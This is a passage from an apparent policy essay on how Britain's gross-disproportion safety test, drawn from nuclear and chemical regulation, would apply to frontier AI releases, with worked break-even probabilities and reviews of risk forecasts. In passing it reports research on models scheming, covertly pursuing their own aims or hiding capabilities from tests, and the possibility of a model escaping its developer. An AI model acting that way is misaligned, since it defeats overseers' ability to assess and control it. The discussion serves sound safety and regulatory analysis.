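A large factor can also make people less safe if it delays other work. Much of the work at Sellafield, a site in Cumbria with large stores of old nuclear waste, is done to reduce risk, and ONR acknowledges that delaying it to add an improvement can do more harm than the improvement prevents. The factor should therefore multiply only the net reduction in risk, after subtracting any risk that the measure or the wait for it creates.

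### How the factor depends on the limits

Fingleton describes nuclear practice more precisely than Locke did. When a proposed installation is at ONR's upper target, the operator may refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. At the lower target, the operator may refuse any measure that costs more than its benefit. The disproportion factor presumably rises from one to ten between the two targets, but Fingleton gives only those two values.

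A factor of one at the lower target means that no disproportion is necessary there. However, the NERA economists cite an earlier edition of ONR's guide, which said that HSE's lawyers expected courts to look for gross disproportion even at the broadly acceptable level, provided the risk was more than fanciful. Locke's figure for low risks to the public was two. So British practice has no settled answer even for the lowest risks.

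A good practical argument for the sliding scale is that the factor rises as risk approaches the limit, which gives operators a growing reason to act before they reach it. With a fixed factor and a strict upper limit, a plant just below the limit faces ordinary demands, while one just above it may have to close. Radov and colleagues doubt, for example, that it was efficient to shut the Dungeness B power station for two months after the Fukushima disaster while its operator improved the flood defences. The risk was at worst close to the limit, and the period was short.

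But the scale also makes the relative test depend on the absolute limits. A neighbour of the chemical plant who would certainly die in the explosion runs a risk of one in 100,000 a year. HSE's limits for the public are one in 10,000 and one in a million, so the neighbour's risk is a tenth of the upper limit and ten times the lower one. If the factor rises by equal steps for each tenfold increase in risk, it is 5.5, and the company must spend up to about £51,000 at the 2003 values. If the factor rises in a straight line with risk, it is only 1.8, and the company must spend up to about £17,000. The company would therefore have to install the £30,000 detection system only on the first reading of the scale.

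If the regulator tightens the upper limit to one in 100,000, the neighbour's risk is at the limit, so the factor is ten and the company must spend up to £92,830. If the regulator instead relaxes the lower limit to one in 100,000, the factor falls to one and the company need spend no more than £9,283. These amounts differ only because of where the regulator set the limits. The chance of an explosion, the cost of the detection system and the value of a life are the same in both cases.

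ONR's draft principles of July 2026 could have this effect. They would raise the lower level for people off site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, while the legal limit stays at 1 mSv. If the factor rises by an equal amount each time the dose doubles, a dose of 0.1 mSv would have a factor of about 4.7 under the old level. Under the new level it would have a factor of one, provided inspectors treat that level as the bottom of the scale. An operator could refuse to install a filter costing twice its benefit, even though it would have had to install the filter under the old level and nobody had learned anything new about it.

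This weakens the argument that a relative test needs no number from outside the case. HSE based its upper limits on the dangers of mining and road traffic, and the sliding factor makes every calculation below those limits depend on the same comparisons. A nuclear operator that never mentions tolerability in its analysis still relies on those limits when it chooses a disproportion factor of four instead of two.

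ONR insists that the duty to reduce risks is legally separate from the framework of limits. This is true of the duty itself, which applies whatever the size of the risk, and most operators meet it by following good practice without using a factor. A legislature could also set the factor without upper or lower limits by using one value, such as three, for all risks. Somebody would still have to choose that value, and people at high risk would lose the extra protection of a factor that rises with risk.

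An AI regulator that copied the nuclear scale would lack its two endpoints, an intolerable level of risk and a negligible one, and would need both to work out a factor for any model in between. Developers and critics who disagreed about those levels would continue to disagree, but they would argue about whether the factor should be two or eight, and the public would be less likely to notice.

### Lord Mance's objection

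All of this assumes that the law requires gross disproportion, which at least one senior judge has denied. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, the case about hearing loss in knitting factories, Lady Justice Smith suggested in the Court of Appeal that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before other considerations could outweigh the desirability of a precaution. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2011, Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires the employer simply to do what is reasonably practicable.

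Fingleton reports Lord Mance's remark as a criticism of the phrase "gross disproportion". As Radov and colleagues quote the passage, Lord Mance rejected Lady Justice Smith's milder wording. This strengthens Fingleton's argument, because a judge who thinks "substantial" is too strict for employers must think the same of "gross".

It is less clear whether the remark binds other courts, and Fingleton notes that lawyers disagree. A court's reasoning binds lower courts when the decision depends on it. A comment on a point the court did not need to decide may persuade them, but they can depart from it. Radov and colleagues write that gross disproportion was not a significant issue in *Baker*, which depended mainly on what the employers should have known about noise and when.

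The five judges also disagreed on this. Lord Kerr, who dissented, said that an employer must establish a gross disproportion. Lord Dyson, in the majority, cited *Edwards* as the classic authority but quoted another judge in that case, Lord Justice Tucker, who spoke of weighing the risk against the measures without mentioning gross disproportion. The NERA economists read the other two as expressing no view. If that is right, Lord Mance's remark probably does not bind lower courts, though they would need a good reason to ignore it.

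Older cases give him some support. In 1937, the question in *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp* was whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved". The House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the phrase again in *Marshall v Gotham* in 1954. According to the legal commentators Elliott and Appleby, whom Radov and colleagues cite, none of the judges used the words "gross disproportion". Two referred to Asquith, whose stricter wording came from the Court of Appeal, a lower court, but three preferred the *Coltness* formula.

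HSE's lawyers nevertheless regard Asquith's words as the key precedent. The Court of Appeal could have settled the question in 2011, in the criminal appeals of Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia, but it said only that what is reasonably practicable depends on all the circumstances, mainly the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the injury and the implications of the suggested precautions. It referred to *Baker* without adopting either test.

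Parliamentary committees have complained about the uncertainty for twenty years. In 2006 a House of Lords committee warned that ill-defined terms could encourage excessive caution. The government replied that the existing approach had stood the test of time, and that gross disproportion allowed for differences in how people value protection against different risks. In 2008 a House of Commons committee recommended that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, review "reasonable practicability", but nothing came of it.

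The NERA economists advised ONR to stop describing gross disproportion as "the legal test", and to look for proportionate spending that takes all the relevant benefits into account. ONR declined to drop the phrase. It considered its reading up to date and said it knew of no case where gross disproportion had led to higher standards for new reactors. But it accepted that the courts are not bound to follow Asquith and promised to say so in its guidance. Its 2025 guide calls the comparison "the usual test" and adds that a court may have to decide in the end.

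Both sides think the word "gross" makes little difference to most nuclear decisions. The economists expected the same results without it wherever good practice applies, and very similar ones elsewhere. If they are right, ONR would lose little by dropping the word and the industry would gain little. The word would matter more in frontier AI, which has few established practices, because more decisions would depend on weighing cost against risk directly. An AI developer would therefore have a strong incentive to take the question to the Supreme Court.

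### Putting the test into a statute

Parliament could end the dispute by defining the test, as Australia has done. Section 18 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 defines "reasonably practicable" as what a person is reasonably able to do after weighing all relevant matters, and lists five of them. The last is cost, which the person considers only after assessing the risk and the available ways of reducing it. The definition keeps the disputed word "grossly", since the person must ask whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". Every Australian state and territory except Victoria has adopted the same model law.

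Britain is not the only country to use gross disproportion, since Australia includes it in its general workplace law. Fingleton writes that the test "is not used internationally" and that the UK is an outlier, and the NERA economists knew of no country that had imitated it. They may be right about nuclear regulators. When European regulators, led by ONR, drafted a common approach to nuclear safety, they removed "grossly" because some national legal systems could not easily have adopted it. The Australian Act also contradicts the claim, made by defenders of the word, that writing it into a statute makes it precise. The Act contains no factor, so an employer who reads it cannot tell whether gross disproportion means three times or thirty.

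In Recommendation 8, Fingleton took the opposite course and asked the government to make regulations by June 2026 under which the test would be whether a measure is proportionate, judged by a list of considerations. The table compares his list with Australia's.

| Consideration | Australia, section 18 | Recommendation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | Listed | Listed |
| How serious it would be | Listed | Listed, with the number of people affected |
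| What the dutyholder knew or ought to have known | Listed | Not listed |
| Whether suitable measures are available | Listed | Not listed, except as "difficulty" |
| Cost | Listed last, including whether it is grossly disproportionate | Listed, with time and difficulty |
| Policy guidance from ministers or regulators | Not listed | Listed |
| Whether the measure would prevent a desirable activity | Not listed | Listed |

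The recommendation removes the disproportion factor without replacing it. If a cost-benefit analysis finds that a measure has a cost of £30,000 and a benefit of £12,600, the company needs a rule for deciding whether to spend the money, and a list of considerations without weights doesn't provide one. "Proportionate" most naturally means a factor of one, so the company could refuse. But the list also includes the number of people affected, so an inspector could still argue for a higher factor, on the grounds that 20 possible deaths make a cost of more than twice the benefit proportionate.

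Fingleton includes policy guidance among the considerations, so ministers could use it to publish a factor, or a scale that depends on their own definition of tolerable risk. This would be clearer than Locke's evidence to an inquiry forty years ago, and someone accountable to voters would have chosen the number. It would also let a minister who wanted more power stations lower the standard without asking Parliament to change the law.

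His change would reach well beyond nuclear power because it would define the duty in the 1974 Act, which covers every workplace, and he names HSE among the bodies responsible for carrying it out. Most of his evidence concerns reactors and the demands of nuclear inspectors. Someone who accepts that evidence could still doubt that the excessive cost of a reactor's ventilation system justifies an easier test for a scaffolding firm.

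In its formal response of March 2026, the government promised to define the term in legislation rather than replace the test with a list. A consultation was due by that summer. Until a definition takes effect, operators and inspectors must work with the wording of the 1974 Act and judges' conflicting readings of it.

The effect of a definition will depend on its form. If it follows Australia's, it will confirm that the law requires disproportion to be "gross", overrule Lord Mance and leave the size of the factor open. A definition that sets a single factor would give operators certainty, but the same multiple would apply to a well-understood crane and to a new reactor with hardly any operating record. A definition that adopts the scale Fingleton describes, with a factor of ten at the upper target and one at the lower, will give legal force to limits that have so far been mostly policy.

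A legislature writing the duty for AI could avoid some of this trouble because it would not have to preserve the 1949 judgment. It could require developers to calculate a safeguard's benefit from an average of credible estimates, count the wider harm openly, and apply a low factor, fixed in the statute, to allow for the developer's interest in the result. The factor would be partly arbitrary, but its purpose would be clear, and the legislature could revise it as regulators learned how far off developers' estimates tend to be.

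## Working the test for a frontier AI release

An invented case shows what the test would require of an AI developer. A company has finished a frontier model and plans to make it available to everyone. It could instead sell access only to organisations it has vetted for the first year. This restriction would cost £500 million and halve the risk, during that year, of an accident that kills 10,000 people. The regulator values preventing a death at £2 million and uses a disproportion factor of 10, both of which have precedents in British practice. The other figures are made up.

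### The break-even probability

The case doesn't state how likely the accident is. Let *p* be its probability over the year without the restriction. The accident would do £20 billion of harm, so halving its probability is worth *p* × £10 billion. The company may refuse the restriction only if the £500 million cost is more than ten times that benefit, which is true when *p* is below 0.5%, or one in 200. The restriction becomes worth requiring at this break-even probability. With a factor of 1 instead of 10, the break-even probability would be 5%.

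The same calculation works for any measure that reduces the risk of a fatal accident:

*break-even probability = cost ÷ (factor × share of the risk removed × deaths × value of preventing a death)*

A regulator that fixes everything on the right-hand side has set a limit on *p*, even if it never states one. That limit changes with the cost of the measure, unlike an absolute limit. The table varies the cost and keeps the rest of the invented case the same, except that the last column replaces the 10,000 deaths with the deaths of all 8 billion people alive.

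| Cost of the restriction | 10,000 deaths, factor 10 | 10,000 deaths, factor 1 | 8 billion deaths, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.6 in a billion |
| £500 million | 0.5% | 5% | 6 in a billion |
| £5 billion | 5% | 50% | 60 in a billion |
| £50 billion | 50% | Never required | 600 in a billion |

The test allows more risk when a precaution is expensive, just as it reasonably allows less when one is cheap. Restricting a release costs a company most when the model would have earned most. If the best-selling models are also the most capable, the companies with the most dangerous products may be allowed the most risk.

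HSE's illustrations leave out this probability. HSE calls it "obviously proportionate" to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. With the values used here, and counting only deaths, the spending is required if the explosion has more than a one-in-3,000 chance of ever happening. The chemical plant in HSE's worked example had a chance of one in 4,000 over its lifetime. At that probability, the company could refuse to spend the £1 million, even with a factor of 10. The judgement seems obvious because readers assume that the danger is real and fairly likely, which is what people dispute about AI.

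### How far the estimates of AI risk differ

Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk come mostly from asking people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause an event with at least a certain number of deaths. Both groups thought a major event more likely than not by 2050. For many questions, the institute also told them to assume a particular pace of AI progress, so that it could partly separate out the risk from rapid near-term progress.

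A 50% chance over 24 years is about 2.9% a year if the risk stays constant. This figure gives only a rough idea of *p*, because it covers the whole industry and the institute's threshold is not 10,000 deaths. If the figure did apply and 20 frontier models shared the risk equally, *p* would be about 0.14% a year for each, and the company could open its model to everyone. If its model accounted for a fifth of the risk, *p* would be 0.58%, and the company would have to restrict access. The experts' forecast doesn't divide the risk among models.

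Estimates differ much more for the worst outcomes. An earlier exercise, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, are more pessimistic than either group and think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with the field's current understanding.

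None of these people could base their estimates on a count of past catastrophes. They combined arguments about how AI might develop with their general forecasting experience, and the form of the question may have influenced their answers. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the team behind an earlier tournament said that the format had shifted the general public's estimates by a surprising amount, and that low-probability forecasting was "very little studied". He expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected because they are more used to thinking about probabilities.

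The choice of disproportion factor looks minor when estimates of *p* differ 170-fold. Suppose that, for the 10,000-death accident, a sceptic puts *p* at 0.01% and a pessimist puts it at 1.7%. On the sceptic's estimate, the restriction is worth £1 million, so the company would have to spend £500 million on it only if the factor were at least 500. On the pessimist's estimate, the restriction is worth £170 million, and a factor of 3 is enough. Whether "gross" means 3 or 10 therefore changes neither conclusion.

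The disagreement matters less when the accident would kill everyone. Spread evenly over about 75 years, the sceptics' 0.12% is roughly one in 60,000 a year. Even if 100 models shared that risk equally, each would have a yearly probability of about 160 in a billion. That is well above the break-even probability of 6 in a billion, so the sceptics would have to accept the restriction too. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, but the margin is wide enough to allow for that. To avoid this conclusion, sceptics have to deny that the restriction would halve the risk. They could reasonably dispute that, because vetting customers does little to stop a model that escapes from its developer's own computers.

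### What a year's delay costs, and who pays

The hypothetical company put the cost of restriction at £500 million, but the break-even probability depends heavily on which losses the company counts. In the table below, the accident would kill 10,000 people and the disproportion factor is 10. Every row after the first includes the £500 million of lost revenue.

| Loss counted | Invented amount | Break-even probability | Who bears it |
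|---|---|---|---|
| Interest on revenue that arrives a year late | £17.5 million | 0.0175% | The developer |
| Revenue lost for good | £500 million | 0.5% | The developer |
| Lost value to users | £4.5 billion more | 5% | Users and their customers |
| Patients who die waiting for a treatment, counted as a cost | 1,000 deaths, or £2 billion more | 2.5% | Patients |
| The same patients, subtracted from the lives saved | 1,000 deaths | 20.5% | Patients |
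| A less careful rival gains customers | Rival's risk rises by 0.3 × *p* | 1.25% | Anyone the rival's model could harm |

The developer's own loss would fall between the first two rows, whose break-even probabilities differ nearly thirtyfold. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they are of little use in estimating what a year-long pause would cost.

Under HSE's rule that dutyholders count only their own costs, the analysis would stop there. Someone who thinks AI will bring large benefits will find this unfair, because most of those benefits go to people other than the developer. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on using complex models in safety-critical engineering, instead includes downstream benefits in its measure of a model's risk. That makes sense when an engineer is choosing between a new model and an established method for the same job, because the engineer can compare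 how well each does it. But a general-purpose model has no single job, and its benefits may be as uncertain as its risks.

An analyst who does count the users' losses must decide whether to add them up. If 100 million users lose £45 each, the total is £4.5 billion, the same as 2,250 deaths valued at £2 million each. Many people would deny that any number of £45 losses could equal a death. The engineer Chauncey Starr, an early writer on acceptable risk, thought harm counts for more when it falls on one person than when it is spread over many. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes his example, in which disabling one person for a year has a higher social cost than disabling 365 people for a day each. A regulator who agreed with Starr would give the users' losses less weight.

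The patients are harder to set aside, because they lose as much as the accident's victims would. If the company counts their deaths as an ordinary cost, the factor of ten applies only to the accident's victims, so each patient counts for a tenth as much. If it subtracts their deaths from the lives saved, the restriction must prevent more than 1,000 deaths on average to save any lives overall. Halving *p* prevents 5,000 × *p* deaths, so *p* must exceed 20% even before the company considers its own £500 million.

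The law puts the duty on developers because it concerns the risks a business creates. A regulator could therefore reply that the developer did not make the patients ill, just as a water company that delays opening a reservoir until the dam is safe isn't to blame for the drought. That doesn't explain why a society choosing a policy should ignore the patients. The regulator should also ask whether the restriction would delay the treatment. If the restriction let medical researchers use the model during the first year, the company could protect the public without making any patients wait.

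Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and considers only people who are already alive. On that basis, he finds even high probabilities of catastrophe "often worth accepting". For example, suppose people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it would then increase their average life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing them all. This calculation covers only life expectancy, and his more complicated models add other considerations. Under many of the assumptions he tests, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

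About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to about 60 million deaths. If the delay halved a probability *p* of extinction, it would save 4 billion × *p* lives on average, so it would save lives overall only if *p* were above 1.5%. This break-even probability is more than two million times higher than the 6 in a billion found when the company counted only its own revenue, because it includes other people's losses.

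Few people accept the assumptions behind this result. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called it a technically correct calculation with almost no relevance to policy. Bostrom replied that he was examining one strand of a more complex moral view and would not endorse that strand by itself. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The biggest practical weakness in using Bostrom's argument against a particular safeguard is that restricting access to one model for a year won't necessarily delay superintelligence by a year, and superintelligence won't necessarily end disease as soon as it arrives.

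Delay also affects dangers unrelated to AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, such as those from engineered diseases, so waiting prolongs humanity's exposure to them. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI's share of it is high and increase it if that share is low. Someone who thinks AI is relatively safe therefore has two reasons to oppose delay, which makes the disagreement about *p* matter even more.

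The last row of the table covers a common argument against acting alone. If the company's restriction sends customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, the rival's risk rises and offsets some of the benefit. If the rival's risk rises by 0.3 × *p*, the restriction reduces the total risk by 0.2 × *p*, and the break-even probability is 1.25%. If it rises by 0.5 × *p* or more, the restriction does not reduce the total risk, and the company never has to adopt it, however dangerous its model is.

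A regulator should be reluctant to accept this argument from every company, even if it may be true of one. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The regulator can remove this problem at home by imposing the restriction on all developers, but it cannot do so abroad, where the argument becomes one about national security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that governments never agreed how much AI risk society should tolerate, and that promoters of AI filled the gap with arms-race logic, which lowers safety thresholds. A company that cites a foreign rival's progress to justify a release should at least have to show how many customers would switch and why the rival's model is more dangerous.

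### When the severity looks infinite

An accident that kills everyone may seem to make the calculation impossible, because no sum of money could match the loss. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss this problem in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk assessment usually combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this difficulty, because the owner of the risk may still release the model after deciding that reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They don't work through any figures.

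ALARP does not help if the severity is infinite. Any measure that reduces the probability at all then has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost is disproportionate to that. The developer would have to take every measure that reduced the probability, including not training the model.

Their claim is more plausible if the severity is enormous but finite. Valuing 8 billion deaths at £2 million each gives £16 quadrillion, well over a hundred times what the world produces in a year, but no one has to pay that total. Halving a risk of 6 in a billion reduces each person's chance of dying by 3 in a billion, which is worth about 0.6 pence to someone who values safety at the British rate. Eight billion such payments come to about £50 million, and the factor of 10 raises this to the £500 million that the company would have to spend. Poorer people would offer less. The sum becomes infinite only if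 the analyst counts an unlimited number of future people or refuses to put any price on extinction.

If extinction is given a finite severity, the company can justify refusing some measures under ALARP. It may refuse to spend £500 million on anything that lowers the yearly probability of extinction by less than about 3 in a billion. But no test could detect so small a change, and almost any safeguard that works at all might lower the probability by at least that much. Even using the sceptics' estimate and dividing the risk among 100 models, the company would have to spend up to about £13 billion to halve its share. Using the concerned group's estimate of 20%, the limit would be more than £2 trillion. Because the law disregards whether a dutyholder can afford a measure, almost any effective safeguard against extinction would be compulsory.

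OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported that a training method had cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the remaining risk. Suppose the released model had a 1% chance of scheming, and a scheming model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Removing that risk would be worth £160 million, and the developer would have to spend up to £1.6 billion to do it. The developer could accept the risk only if no measure costing £1.6 billion or less would remove it.

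ALARP directs attention to the improvement a measure makes rather than to the total danger. A fourth monitoring system may add nothing if it has the same blind spot as the first three, and the developer can then leave it out without putting a price on extinction. But that decision is easy because the measure is useless. ALARP helps much less with safeguards that probably work a little, and most proposed AI safeguards are of this kind.

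A developer could also argue that extinction is not among the "reasonably foreseeable hazardous events" that HSE says the duty covers. If a court agreed, that one yes-or-no decision would reduce the value at stake from £16 quadrillion to nothing, on a question where experts' estimates differ 170-fold.

### The missing numbers in company frameworks

A developer could settle some of this uncertainty, or at least expose it, by publishing its own estimates. Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined versions of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated between December 2023 and March 2025. In those versions, none of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe. The three wrote their critique for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has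 long warned about superintelligence, though the views are their own.

They argue that these omissions imply more confidence than anyone could justify. The frameworks list the dangers companies can foresee and set thresholds for each, but a list of known dangers doesn't give the total risk. The companies also tend to treat test results as the measure of a model's full ability, when a test can only show the minimum a model can do. A model may do better with different prompts or further training, or it may hide what it can do.

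Anthropic, for example, recognised in its framework that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic would have been justified in leaving persuasion out if it had good evidence that the risk was below some stated percentage, but that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small.

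The break-even calculation supports their argument. If the invented company refuses the £500 million restriction and claims to have met the duty, it implies that the chance of a 10,000-death accident is below 0.5%. If it agrees that the restriction would halve the risk of extinction, it also implies that this risk is below 6 in a billion. An engineer who made such a claim about a reactor would have to defend it with data on pumps and valves, but a developer can avoid defending its estimate by never stating it.

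Collman and colleagues want companies to publish the total risk they expect to create, how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and how much residual risk they will accept. Companies should explain each figure, and those that rely on a cost-benefit argument should estimate the benefits too. Critics would no doubt dispute the numbers, and Collman and colleagues say this is part of the reason to publish them, because people can correct a number they can see. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

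NASA can draw on tested components and a long record of launches, whereas an AI developer's total would include a guess about dangers nobody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company whose release depends on a low estimate has a reason to produce one. Publishing the estimate would let a regulator compare it with other people's and ask what explains the difference, though it would not make the estimate reliable.

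Collman and colleagues also apply a different test from ALARP. They want developers to halt any approach whose total risk exceeds its expected benefits, even if every reasonably practicable safeguard is in place. They believe an honest estimate would show that frontier AI fails this test. A company may share their aim of transparency but expect a different result.

Companies have revised some of their frameworks since then, but the gap remains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frameworks still tend to judge risks one at a time, and often lack an explicit way for a developer to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable.

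### How a regulator could repair the test

The simplest fix is for a regulator to publish the inputs: the value of preventing a death, the disproportion factor and the losses that a developer may count. Two companies with the same evidence would then reach the same answer. This assumes that the regulator has the authority to make these choices, which are partly moral, and that it can obtain the evidence, which Koessler and colleagues describe as divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points.

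The probability would still be the hardest input to set. If the regulator gave equal weight to the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%, the ordinary average would be about 10%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, would be about 1.5%. The choice of average would change the estimate more than sixfold, and so would the choice of people to ask.

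Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the final result. For a biological attack, the steps might run from having the idea to releasing the weapon. But small errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. If five assessors each give a 20% chance of success at their step, the chance that all five steps succeed is about 0.03%. If each says 40%, it is about 1%. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the steps are independent, and a model that helps with one may well help with the others.

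A regulator could instead accept that it will never have a single figure and use ranges. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. They describe robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues caution that the method's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

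Break-even probabilities would make this approach easier to use. Suppose informed estimates of the probability of the 10,000-death accident run from 0.01% to 2%. A safeguard that halves the risk for £5 million has a break-even probability of 0.005%, so everyone with an estimate in that range should support it. If the safeguard cost £5 billion, its break-even probability would be 5%, and none of them would require it. The regulator could then limit debate to measures in between, such as the £500 million restriction. This assumes that people can agree on which estimates are plausible and how well each measure works. The regulator would still have to decide how cautious to be about the disputed measures.

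A third repair is to apply an upper limit on risk before weighing any costs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles for defining such limits for frontier models. HSE's limit for an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is one in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. In the invented case, if the model has a 0.4% chance of killing 10,000 people, the relative test lets the company open it to everyone. HSE's limit would forbid this, even if the restriction halved the risk to 0.2%. The relative test allows a risk that British regulators would not accept from a chemical plant, mainly because the restriction costs so much.

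The regulator would have to justify its limit, and existing limits offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances made a yearly chance above one in 10,000 unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was one in a billion. The Dutch nuclear regulator makes its limit a hundred times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths. Its limit for 10,000 deaths is therefore one in 100 billion a year, and no AI developer could show that its system meets that.

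Koessler and colleagues think benefits should influence where a regulator sets the limit, even if developers can't use them to justify exceeding it. The regulator would still face the dispute about medical and economic gains, but only once instead of at every release. They note that maritime regulators took their target ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and estimated aviation's benefits from company revenue. They add that this method would miss much of what AI might contribute to science.

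Some lawyers would justify a limit by precaution instead. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" would support regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Sunstein still wants governments to choose the cheapest effective way of reducing such a risk. The European Commission put less weight on cost in 2000, when it wrote that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". Precaution can justify acting before the evidence is complete, but somebody must still decide which possibilities are serious enough to act on, because taking precautions against all of them would rule out every new technology.

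The remaining repair is to rely on good practice, so that a developer who takes recognised measures need not estimate *p*. Feakins and colleagues compare the safety levels that AI companies set for themselves with the "safety integrity levels" of other industries, which specify how reliable a protective system must be. Industry standards usually support those levels, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Relying on good practice also assumes that whoever writes the standards can tell which measures are strong enough. The EU's Code of Practice at least calls for developers to leave a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

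Good practice can also drift towards greater risk if developers judge themselves by one another. Many now estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline that may be a competitor's latest model. If ten successive models each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each developer can truthfully call its own addition small, while the total rises by one percentage point. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date. But it would then have to estimate how much the total risk had risen since, which is the kind of estimate that relying on good practice was supposed to avoid.

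## Judging whether the duty has been met

A company that has costed every safeguard must still convince someone else that it has done enough. In Britain, the dutyholder argues that it has, often in a safety case, and an expert regulator challenges the argument. A court can convict a dutyholder that fails to prove it has done enough. AI developers have begun to write such arguments, but it is less clear who can challenge them.

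### The operator, the inspector and the court

Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, operators of Britain's major chemical sites must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and demonstrate in writing to the regulator that they have done so. HSE applies the same tests to this phrase as to SFAIRP and ALARP. The rules grew out of an explosion at Flixborough in 1974, which killed 28 workers, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy two years later.

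In *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, Rushton and Finch (2018) describe how operators show in practice that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. They are consultants who help operators prepare these arguments, so they write from the operators' side and don't count how often demonstrations fail. In their view, the regulations add only that operators must share their reasoning with the regulator. The written argument can be short if good practice covers the whole activity and the operator follows it. Otherwise the operator must say which parts of the activity good practice doesn't cover, what other measures it considered and why it rejected any of them.

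The regulator asks questions on the public's behalf but does not normally choose the technology. An imposed choice might prove wrong or go out of date, and it would favour whichever firm owned the patent. Rushton and Finch compare the regulator to a bridge inspector, who has to judge whether a bridge will hold but may not be able to design one.

In one of their cases, an operator monitored both the fuel and the oxygen in a reactor. The regulator inferred that the operator prevented explosions by keeping the mixture too rich in fuel to burn, and asked why the operator did not class the fuel monitor as safety equipment. The operator replied that it prevented explosions by keeping the oxygen too low, so the oxygen monitor was critical to safety and the fuel monitor only helped to run the process. The regulator's inference was wrong, but its question made the operator say which instrument its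 safety depended on.

An AI regulator could ask developers the same thing. In a safety case for frontier AI, developers typically argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If a developer relies on the model's lack of ability, a poor capability test is as serious as a broken oxygen monitor. If it relies on filters, the regulator should focus on trying to get past them.

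The possibility of a court case affects operators even if no case is ever brought. Rushton and Finch say that, because the defendant bears the burden of proof, the chemical regulations in effect require operators to "get their defence in first".

### How a demonstration goes wrong

An operator can produce a long safety report without making an argument. Rushton and Finch picture a builder who stands with his back to a river and throws bricks over his shoulder. When the inspector says he can see no bridge, the builder asks how many more bricks it will take. The bricks stand for data sheets, diagrams and equipment specifications, which are accurate and perhaps expensive to produce. But the operator has not explained why they mean the plant is safe.

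The table lists this and other failures, with a sign that a regulator could look for.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The operator never lists its options | The report describes the safeguards in place but names no measure that the operator rejected |
| It splits a measure | Parts that work only together have separate calculations, or a measure gets credit for only one of the hazards it reduces |
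| It bundles measures | A cheap safeguard appears only in a package with an expensive one |
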